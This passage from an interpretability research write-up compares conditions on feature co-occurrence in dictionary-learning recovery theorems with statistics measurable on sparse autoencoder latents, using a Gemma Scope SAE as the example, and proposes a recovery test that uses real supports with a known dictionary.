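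For symmetric values of varying size, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove that it is enough if, for each direction $i$ and each small set $T$ of other directions, a small but non-negligible fraction of samples contain $i$ and nothing from $T$. This only has to hold for sets $T$ up to a size that grows as a power of $\log M$. The random part of the semirandom model ensures this condition. The supports can be almost as large as $n$, provided that $A$ nearly preserves the length of every sparse vector.

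If all the values are $\pm 1$, another sufficient condition is that every triple of directions occurs together in at least a fraction $1/n^c$ of samples, for some constant $c$. Supports can again be almost as large as $n$.

To show that pairs are not enough, they construct a counterexample with four perpendicular columns $a_1, \dots, a_4$ and four alternatives:

$$\begin{aligned}
b_1 &= \tfrac12(a_1 + a_2 + a_3 + a_4), & b_2 &= \tfrac12(a_1 + a_2 - a_3 - a_4),\\
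b_3 &= \tfrac12(a_1 - a_2 - a_3 + a_4), & b_4 &= \tfrac12(a_1 - a_2 + a_3 - a_4).
\end{aligned}$$

Every sample contains exactly two of the four columns, each pair is equally likely, and the values are $\pm 1$. Any such sample is also a combination of exactly two of the alternative columns with values of $\pm 1$. For example, $a_1 + a_2 = b_1 + b_2$, and $a_1 - a_2 = b_3 + b_4$. Both dictionaries produce the same 24 possible samples with the same probabilities, so they can't be told apart with any amount of data. The number of dictionaries that fit the data grows exponentially with the number of such blocks in the dictionary.

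A sample with three of the columns would distinguish the true dictionary from the alternative. The vector $a_1 + a_2 + a_3$ has three coefficients of 1 in the true dictionary, but one of 1.5 and three of $\pm 0.5$ in the alternative. Pairwise measurements would do little to reveal the problem, since each pair has a joint probability of 1/6 where independence predicts 1/4, a lift of 2/3.

The counterexample depends on all the coefficients having the same size. A sample $a_1 + 1.5\,a_2$ needs two coefficients in the true dictionary but four in the alternative, so data with varying coefficients would reveal the true columns. The counterexample also doesn't show that every triple has to occur. If every sample contained only one direction, the dictionary would be obvious even though no two directions occurred together.

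The first sufficient condition fails for nested pairs, where direction $i$ never appears without $j$, but the triples condition can still hold. For exclusive pairs, where $i$ and $j$ never appear together, the triples condition fails and the first condition can hold. In the nested case, values of $\pm 1$ rule out an alternative that the supports alone don't. Replacing $a_i$ with $a_i - \lambda a_j$ would change the coefficient of $a_j$ to $x_j + \lambda x_i$, which is not always $\pm 1$. SAE codes have varying, non-negative strengths, so this constraint doesn't apply to them.

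### A guarantee for training a sparse autoencoder

Neither of these papers analyzes an SAE. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, present what they believe is the first SAE training algorithm with a proof that it recovers the true features. Their coefficients are non-negative, as in an SAE, and the main conditions on them are:

- At most $s$ features are active on a token, where $s$ is a constant that doesn't grow with the dictionary.
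- When a feature is active, its average strength is not close to zero.
- Features rarely occur together, in the sense that

$$\rho_2 = \max_{i \neq j} \Pr[j \text{ active} \mid i \text{ active}] \ll \frac{1}{\sqrt{M}}.$$

(In the paper, $n$ is the number of features and $d$ is the dimension.) Since $\rho_2$ is a maximum over ordered pairs, it equals the largest overlap coefficient in the dictionary, so one strictly nested pair makes it 1. It would have to be far below 0.01 with 10,000 features and far below 0.001 with a million.

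In another respect, the condition is looser than that of Arora and colleagues. With 10,000 features and three active per token, the average firing rate is 0.0003. For two features with that rate, a conditional probability of 0.01 corresponds to a lift of 33. The condition allows lifts up to a ceiling somewhere below 33, and this ceiling rises as the dictionary grows. It also allows pairs of features that never fire together. However, frequent features can violate the condition even when they are independent of the others. A feature active on 5 per cent of tokens accompanies an unrelated feature 5 per cent of the time, which exceeds the limit once there are more than 400 features.

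In the paper's identifiability result, low co-occurrence makes the matrix of coefficients nearly invertible, meaning that a linear transformation of the data approximately recovers the feature directions. The result doesn't assume a probability distribution or a known number of features. Two dictionaries count as equivalent if one only splits the other's features into finer parts.

The training theorem also assumes that the feature directions are random and that all features are about equally frequent, up to a factor that grows slowly with $M$. It covers a simplified algorithm with a fixed negative offset for every latent and an output so small that latents don't influence each other during training. The SAE must be very wide. With three equally strong features per token and latents that fire on 1 per cent of tokens, the formula gives a width of about a million latents per feature.

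In simulations, SAEs much smaller than the theorem requires were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute this to an interaction that the theorem leaves out, in which latents stop moving toward a feature once another latent has learned it. Recovery dropped significantly when half of the features occurred less than 0.3 times as often as the other half. A version with several groups of latents, each with a different target firing rate, handled this imbalance better.

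The simulation of co-occurrence used 256 features in 48 dimensions, three active features per sample and an SAE with 2,048 latents. A feature counted as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above 0.946. The recovery rate fell sharply as $\rho_2$ approached $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.0625. For two features that fire at the average rate of 3/256, a $\rho_2$ of 0.0625 means a lift of about 5.

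The result agrees with the theorem but is weak evidence for the square root in particular. The number of active features divided by the dimension, 3/48, is also 0.0625, so the same plot would support a threshold that depends on the dimension instead. Repeating the test with different numbers of features in the same dimension would distinguish the two. The theorem guarantees recovery below the threshold but doesn't imply failure above it.

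### Nested and exclusive pairs under each condition

The theorems differ most clearly in whether they allow strictly nested pairs and exclusive pairs:

| Condition on supports | Result | Nested pair allowed | Exclusive pair allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent entries | Algorithm | No | No |
| Joint probabilities bounded above (Arora, Ge and Moitra) | Algorithm | No | Yes |
| Pair probabilities of order $k^2/M^2$ (Arora and colleagues) | Algorithm | No | No |
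| A small share of random supports (Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan) | Algorithm | No | Yes |
| Every direction sometimes appears without any small set of others | Identifiability | No | Yes |
| Every triple occurs together, values of $\pm 1$ | Identifiability | Yes | No |
| $\rho_2$ far below $1/\sqrt{M}$ (Chen and colleagues) | Both | No | Yes |

None of the conditions allows both, but a hierarchy of concepts, like the trees in SynthSAEBench, typically contains both. The semirandom model comes closest because it allows the hierarchy to hold in nearly all samples. The rare exceptions would still have to resemble random supports, with narrow concepts appearing without their broad one. This comparison does not show whether measured latents meet any of the conditions.

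The consequences of violating a condition also depend on the type of result. If correlated supports break the two-sample reweighting, another algorithm may still succeed, as the semirandom result proves. But no algorithm can choose between two dictionaries that produce exactly the same data, as in the four-column example, without further assumptions. In an intermediate case, the supports determine the dictionary, but nobody has found an efficient algorithm to recover it. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan leave open whether polynomial time is enough for supports of nearly $n$ directions, either in the semirandom model or under their identifiability conditions.

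## Testing those assumptions on measured latents

We can't directly check the recovery theorems' conditions on the support of $x$, but we can compute the same quantities for an SAE's latents, using the width $m$ in place of $M$ and the mean L0 in place of $k$. The results show whether the latents would meet a theorem's conditions if they were the true directions.

| Condition on the true supports | Statistic for the latents | How to estimate it | What would count as failure |
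|---|---|---|---|
| Each entry is non-zero independently | Variance of $K$ (active latents per token) divided by $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$, and the lift of each pair | Firing and joint counts | Values clearly different from 1 |
| All directions are about equally frequent | Largest and smallest $p_i$, divided by L0$/m$ | Firing counts, without dead latents | A range that widens as dictionaries grow |
| Every pair has a joint probability of order $k^2/M^2$ | Largest and smallest $p_{ij}$, divided by (L0$/m)^2$ | Joint counts, for pairs with a large expected count | Pairs that never fire together, or a largest value that keeps growing |
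| $\rho_2$ is far below $1/\sqrt{M}$ | Largest $P(j \mid i)$, reported beside the largest $p_j$ | Pick the pair on half of the documents, measure it on the rest | A value near or above $1/\sqrt{m}$ |
| Every triple occurs together | Share of triples never seen | Random triples with a large expected count | More unseen triples than in a shuffled table |
| A few active directions raise the chance of another by at most a constant factor | Largest $P(i \mid T)$ for small sets $T$, divided by L0$/m$ | Greedy search | A factor that grows with the dictionary |
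| Each direction sometimes appears without any small set of others | Share of latent $i$'s tokens on which nothing in $T$ fires | Greedy search for the worst $T$ | No tokens left |
| Few directions are active at once | L0 | Compare with $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ | L0 well above the limit |
| Coefficients average zero | Mean of $z_i$ on tokens where $j$ is active | Direct average | A mean clearly different from zero |

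The numbers below are for the Gemma Scope SAE in which Clarke and colleagues found the quantity cluster. It has 16,384 latents and a mean L0 of about 80, so its mean firing rate is about 0.0049.

### Firing rates and pairs

For this SAE, the benchmarks of Arora and colleagues are $k/M = 0.0049$ for single directions and $k^2/M^2 = 2.4 \times 10^{-5}$ for pairs. The firing rate of a latent that fires on 10 per cent of tokens is 20 times the first benchmark, while that of a latent that fires on 0.01 per cent is a fiftieth of it.

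Unequal rates also affect the pair statistic. Two independent latents that each fire at a rate of 0.0001 fire together at about 1/2,400 of the pair benchmark, even though their lift is 1. Researchers should therefore report lift as well, to distinguish pairs whose latents are rare from pairs that fire together less often than chance. In a nested pair, the narrower latent fires only when the broader one does. If the narrower latent has the average firing rate, the pair fires together at 205 times the benchmark, which is $m$ divided by L0.

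Mutually exclusive latents violate the lower bound whatever its constant, but a count of zero doesn't prove that two latents are mutually exclusive. In 2.048 million tokens, two independent latents with average rates should fire together about 49 times. If repetition within documents makes the sample equivalent to only 180,000 independent tokens, the expected count is in effect about 4, and more than a million independent pairs could show a zero by chance. Even with fully independent tokens, we can only conclude from a zero count that $p_{ij}$ is below about $3/N$ at 95 per cent confidence, which is 6 per cent of the benchmark here.

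### The largest conditional probability

The limit on $\rho_2$ that Chen and colleagues assume is $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}$, or 0.0078, if the number of true features equals the width. A simple count shows how little room this leaves. When latent $i$ fires, 79 others fire with it on average, if every token has 80 active latents. Therefore

$$\sum_{j \neq i} P(j \mid i) = 79, \qquad \rho_2 \ge \frac{79}{16{,}383} = 0.0048.$$

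The second step holds because the largest of 16,383 numbers can't be below their average. No arrangement of supports can bring $\rho_2$ below 62 per cent of the limit, so $\rho_2$ can't be "far below" the limit. In general, L0 has to be far below $\sqrt{m}$, which is 128 here. A wider dictionary with the same L0 makes this requirement easier to meet.

Unequal firing rates make the condition harder to meet, since frequent latents can exceed the limit even when they are independent. Here, a latent that fires on 1 per cent of tokens is frequent enough to do so, and one that fires on 10 per cent, the cutoff for "dense" in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, exceeds the limit by a factor of 13. A high $\rho_2$ is therefore evidence of dependence only if it is well above the largest firing rate. Recomputing $\rho_2$ without the dense latents helps to locate the problem, but the theorem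 still doesn't apply, because those latents still contribute to the activation vectors.

Sampling noise can also push $\rho_2$ over the limit, because $\rho_2$ is the largest of 268 million ratios, one for each ordered pair. Even if all latents were independent and equally frequent, a sample of 2.048 million tokens would give a $\rho_2$ of about 0.009. The problem is worse for rare latents. If a latent fires fewer than 128 times, a single co-occurrence with any other latent puts its ratio over the limit. Choosing the pair with the highest ratio on half of the documents and measuring its ratio on the other half removes this bias.

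For the Gemma SAE, existing data on the quantity cluster suggest an answer. Its hub was active in every case that Clarke and colleagues plotted. If those cases are typical, the hub's conditional probability given the "some of" or "all of" latent is close to 1. That is about 128 times the limit, and the hub's own firing rate can't explain it unless the hub fires on nearly every token.

### Triples

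A dictionary of 16,384 latents has $7.3 \times 10^{11}$ triples. A token with 80 active latents contains

$$\frac{80 \times 79 \times 78}{6} = 82{,}160$$

of them, so covering every triple takes at least 8.9 million tokens, even if no triple ever repeats. (If L0 varies, the average number of triples per token is higher. With half of the tokens at 40 and half at 120, the minimum falls to 5 million.) A sample of 2.048 million tokens with 80 active latents each must miss at least 77 per cent of triples.

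Real coverage needs far more text, because triples do repeat. If supports were random sets of 80 latents, 8.9 million tokens would still miss 37 per cent of the triples, and seeing every one would take about 240 million tokens. Unequal firing rates push the requirement out of reach:

| Firing rate of each of three independent latents | Tokens needed to expect 3 joint firings |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3 million |
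| 0.0049 | 26 million |
| 0.001 | 3 billion |
| 0.0001 | 3 trillion |

The raw share of unseen triples therefore mostly measures the sample size. A better method is to draw a million random triples from those with an expected count of at least 10, and for each one count the tokens where all three latents fire by intersecting their token lists. Repeating this on a table shuffled to keep each latent's number of firings and each token's L0 shows how many zeros to expect by chance. A single pair that never fires together rules out 16,382 triples, so the researcher should also report how many of the unseen triples contain such a pair.

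### Conditional firing given small sets

The limit that Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan place on conditional firing covers sets $T$ of up to order $\log M$ active directions. The natural logarithm of 16,384 is 9.7, so ten is a sensible size to try. Nobody can check every set of ten latents, but a greedy search can look for bad cases:

1. For latent $i$, find the latent $t_1$ with the highest $P(i \mid t_1)$.
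2. Among the tokens where $t_1$ fires, find the latent that raises the probability of $i$ the most, and add it to $T$.
3. Continue until $T$ has ten members or fewer than 100 tokens remain.
4. Measure $P(i \mid T)$ on documents that the search didn't use.

Dividing the result by 0.0049 gives an estimate of the constant $\tau$. The estimate can't exceed 205, and a single strictly nested pair is enough to reach that value if its broad latent has average frequency. The search gives only a lower bound because it can miss two latents that predict $i$ together but not separately.

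A high $\tau$ doesn't contradict the semirandom model, because only the model's small random part has to meet the condition. The researcher can't tell which tokens would belong to that part, so it is more useful to test for the samples it is meant to provide, which contain $i$ but nothing from a small set $T$.

The greedy search for this condition starts with all the tokens on which $i$ fires. It finds the latent that is active on the most of them, removes those tokens, and repeats. Greedy covering always removes at least 63 per cent of what the best set of the same size would remove, so if more than 37 per cent of the tokens remain after ten steps, no set of ten latents covers all of them. With independent latents at average rates, over 90 per cent should remain. If $i$ is strictly nested within another latent, none remain after one step. Dense latents can also remove most of the tokens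 without any dependence, since ten independent latents that each fire on half of all tokens would leave only one token in 1,024.

### The number of active latents

Typical SAEs are well above the limit that Arora and colleagues place on $k$, even with its constant and $\mu$ set to 1:

| Language model | Dimension $n$ | $\sqrt{n}/\log n$ | L0 of an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 768 | 4.2 | 42 |
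| GPT-2 large | 1,280 | 5.0 | 64 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 6.2 | 80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3,584 | 7.3 | 100 |

The GPT-2 large and Gemma 2 9B SAEs are the ones Levinson trained for *MetaSAEs*. L0 is 10 to 14 times the limit in all four cases, and the limit is itself generous because it sets $\mu$ to 1. Among 16,384 random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the largest cosine similarity is about 0.12, which makes $\mu$ about 5.8 and lowers the limit to about one active direction.

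A direct calculation shows what the limit protects against. Suppose the algorithm already has the exact dictionary, with random directions, and every coefficient is $+1$ or $-1$. Its decoding step then counts a column as active if the column's inner product with the sample exceeds 0.5 in size. The other active directions add interference with a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{(k-1)/n}$:

| Active directions | Interference (standard deviation) | Inactive columns wrongly counted as active, per sample |
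|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 2 |
| 80 | 0.19 | 113 |

At an L0 of 80, false detections outnumber true ones, even with a perfect dictionary and random supports. At 22, the lowest L0 available for this layer and width, decoding is almost perfect, although 22 is more than three times the value the formula gives. Arora and colleagues remark that alternating minimization doesn't appear to work much beyond their bound in practice either. These figures are consistent with that remark if "much beyond" allows for a constant factor of a few.

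### Signs and strengths

The condition that coefficients average zero fails for any two SAE latents that ever fire together. SAE codes are never negative, so the mean of $z_i$ over the tokens where another latent $j$ is active is then positive. Non-negative codes also violate Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's assumption that values are symmetric about zero. Chen and colleagues assume non-negative coefficients, so their theorem avoids this problem.

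Subtracting one randomly chosen activation vector from another would restore the symmetry. If $y = Ax$ and $y' = Ax'$, the coefficients of $y - y'$ are $x - x'$, which are as likely to be positive as negative. But this roughly doubles the number of active directions, from 80 to about 160. It also turns dependence between supports into dependence between signs. For two rare directions, the average product of their signs when both are present is

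$$\frac{\text{lift} - 1}{\text{lift} + 1}.$$

This is zero only for independent pairs. Arora and colleagues also require the values to be pairwise independent given the support, so the repair fails for any strongly associated pair.

A researcher can test that requirement by computing the correlation between two latents' strengths on the tokens where both fire. The "some of" and "all of" latents probably fail it, since one weakens as the other strengthens. Arora and colleagues also assume that non-zero values stay away from zero. To check this, a researcher can divide a low percentile of each latent's active strengths by their root mean square. A JumpReLU SAE's learned thresholds help here by setting a minimum for each latent's active strengths.

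### Why averages and Jaccard graphs can't settle the question

Every condition on pairs concerns the worst pair in the dictionary, which an average over pairs hides. Suppose 1,000 pairs in a dictionary of 16,384 latents have a lift of 205 and the rest are independent. The average lift is then 1.0015. But if the latents in those 1,000 pairs fire at the average rate, each pair is strictly nested, so $\rho_2$ is 1.

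Levinson's mean absolute phi has the same weakness. In a dictionary of 20,480 latents, 1,000 pairs that always fired together would add only about 0.000005 to the mean, half the variation of 0.00001 that Levinson found between SAEs trained in the same way. A change in the mean therefore does not show whether the dictionary meets a support condition.

A Jaccard graph can miss both exclusive and nested pairs, so it can't confirm any of these conditions. It can, however, show that $\rho_2$ is too high. For any pair,

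$$\rho_2 \ge \frac{2J}{1+J},$$

so a similarity of 0.004 is enough to exceed 0.0078. But two latents with so low a similarity would hardly ever share an edge after thresholding, so a graph with no edges left wouldn't show that the condition holds.

### Which statistics researchers have published

Researchers routinely publish L0, and firing rates are easy to find. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, has them for Gemma Scope, according to *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. For pairs of latents, Clarke and colleagues plotted the distribution of joint counts against the products of the firing rates, and Levinson published the distribution of phi. Neither reports the largest and smallest joint rates relative to the benchmark, though their counts would be enough to compute both.

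No study seems to have reported $\rho_2$ for a language-model SAE. Chen and colleagues varied it only in synthetic data. They also trained SAEs on activations of the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, but for these they plotted each neuron's strength, firing rate and consistency between seeds instead. In an SAE with about 66,000 neurons, the neurons that stood out most clearly from their own background activity tended to fire on about 1 per cent of tokens. If the model also had about 66,000 features, the limit on $\rho_2$ would be 0.0039, and two independent neurons firing at that rate would exceed it.

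Published values of phi also give a lower bound on $\rho_2$, because $\rho_2$ is at least as large as the phi of any pair. The most strongly associated pairs in Levinson's baseline SAE had a phi of about 0.13, compared with 0.007 for $1/\sqrt{20{,}480}$. Li and colleagues came closest to measuring $\rho_2$ directly. They computed the overlap coefficient for every pair, and the maximum of those values is $\rho_2$, but they counted joint firings by block rather than by token.

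No one seems to have published the share of unseen triples or results for either greedy search, and published strength correlations cover only selected clusters.

### What one dataset can't refute

The theorems hold "up to constants", and the papers don't give the constants. The condition that $p_{ij}$ is of order $k^2/M^2$ describes how $p_{ij}$ scales across a series of problems as $M$ grows. In a single dataset, all the positive joint rates lie between two constant multiples of $k^2/M^2$, so the condition can't fail unless a joint probability is exactly zero, which no sample can prove. The triples condition is equally flexible. It requires a frequency of at least $1/n^c$ for some constant $c$. With $n = 2{,}304$, a triple that occurs once in a trillion tokens satisfies it with $c = 3.6$.

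Setting the constants to 1 doesn't solve the problem, because random supports can then fail too. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan describe the sets $T$ in their identifiability condition as having about $\log n$ members, but the formal condition allows more than $\log^4 M$, up to a constant. For 16,384 directions, that is about 8,900 members, more than half of the dictionary. Practically no random support of 80 directions would avoid such a set.

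The strength condition in Chen and colleagues' training theorem has the same difficulty. After each token's coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, every feature must have a squared strength well above $\log\log M/\log M$ on at least a fraction $1/\text{polylog}(M)$ of its occurrences, where $\text{polylog}(M)$ is some fixed power of $\log M$. For 16,384 features, $\log\log M/\log M$ is 0.23, so at most four features per token can reach it. If the fraction is $1/\log M$, or about a tenth, then an average of eight of the 80 active features per token would have to reach it, which is impossible. If the fraction is $1/\log^2 M$, the required average drops to fewer than one feature per token.

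Arora and colleagues state that they could relax most of their assumptions by restricting the sparsity further, but they don't work out by how much. A dictionary that fails one condition might therefore still qualify if fewer directions were active.

Measuring how the constants change with size is more informative. If L0 stays at 80 while the width rises from 16,384 to about a million, the $\tau$ of a nested pair with average rates rises from 205 to about 13,000, so it doesn't behave like a constant. But a wider SAE doesn't give the language model more true directions. Comparing language models of increasing size would be closer to what the theorems describe, though nobody knows how $M$ changes between them.

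### A proposed test with real supports and a known dictionary

Because the conditions are sufficient but perhaps not necessary, a direct test of recovery would be more useful than a list of violations. Chen and colleagues already tested recovery with a known random dictionary and synthetic supports. The proposal here is to replace the synthetic supports with those of a real SAE:

1. Run text through an SAE and record which latents fire on each token. Drop latents with fewer than 1,000 firings.
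2. Draw a random dictionary $A$ with one column of length 1 for each remaining latent.
3. For each token, give every active latent a coefficient of $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and compute $y = Ax$.
4. Run a dictionary learning algorithm on the vectors $y$, without giving it $A$ or the supports.
5. Count a column as recovered if some learned direction has a cosine similarity above 0.9 with it, ignoring sign.
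6. Repeat with shuffled supports that keep each latent's firing count and each token's L0, using the same dictionary.
7. Repeat everything with several dictionaries and shuffles.

The values and dictionary fit the theory, so any consistent difference in recovery must come from how the supports are arranged. An equal mixture of two perpendicular columns has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each, so the cutoff of 0.9 keeps the test from counting it as either.

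The SAE should have a low L0. At an L0 of 80, decoding would fail even with shuffled supports, as the calculation above shows, so the comparison would be uninformative. The Gemma Scope SAE with an L0 of 22 is a better choice. For that SAE, the algorithm of Arora and colleagues would need about 360,000 samples per step and some $10^{13}$ operations, plus about $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations to find its starting point, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. A single graphics processor could handle this. The test should also include ordinary SAE training, since that is the algorithm people use.

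| Recovery with shuffled supports | Recovery with real supports | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The dependence in these supports doesn't stop this algorithm |
| High | Low | The dependence does stop it |
| Low | Low | The problem is too hard for another reason, such as L0 or unequal firing rates |
| Low | High | The real arrangement of supports makes the columns easier to find |

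In the second case, the researcher could check whether the lost columns have a high conditional probability given another latent, and whether the algorithm learned mixtures of the two. Another algorithm might still succeed on the same data. The researcher could then add a small share of tokens with random supports to imitate the semirandom model and measure how many such tokens each algorithm needs.

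A good result would have limits because the supports come from an SAE, where absorption may already have removed many of the joint firings between general and specific latents, making the test easier than the real problem. A random dictionary also removes any tendency for related features to have similar directions. Using the SAE's own decoder directions as the known dictionary would restore some of that similarity, and using the real activation strengths instead of random signs would show how much the algorithm depends on symmetric values. Making each change separately, with a shuffled version for comparison, would leave only one possible cause for a drop in recovery.
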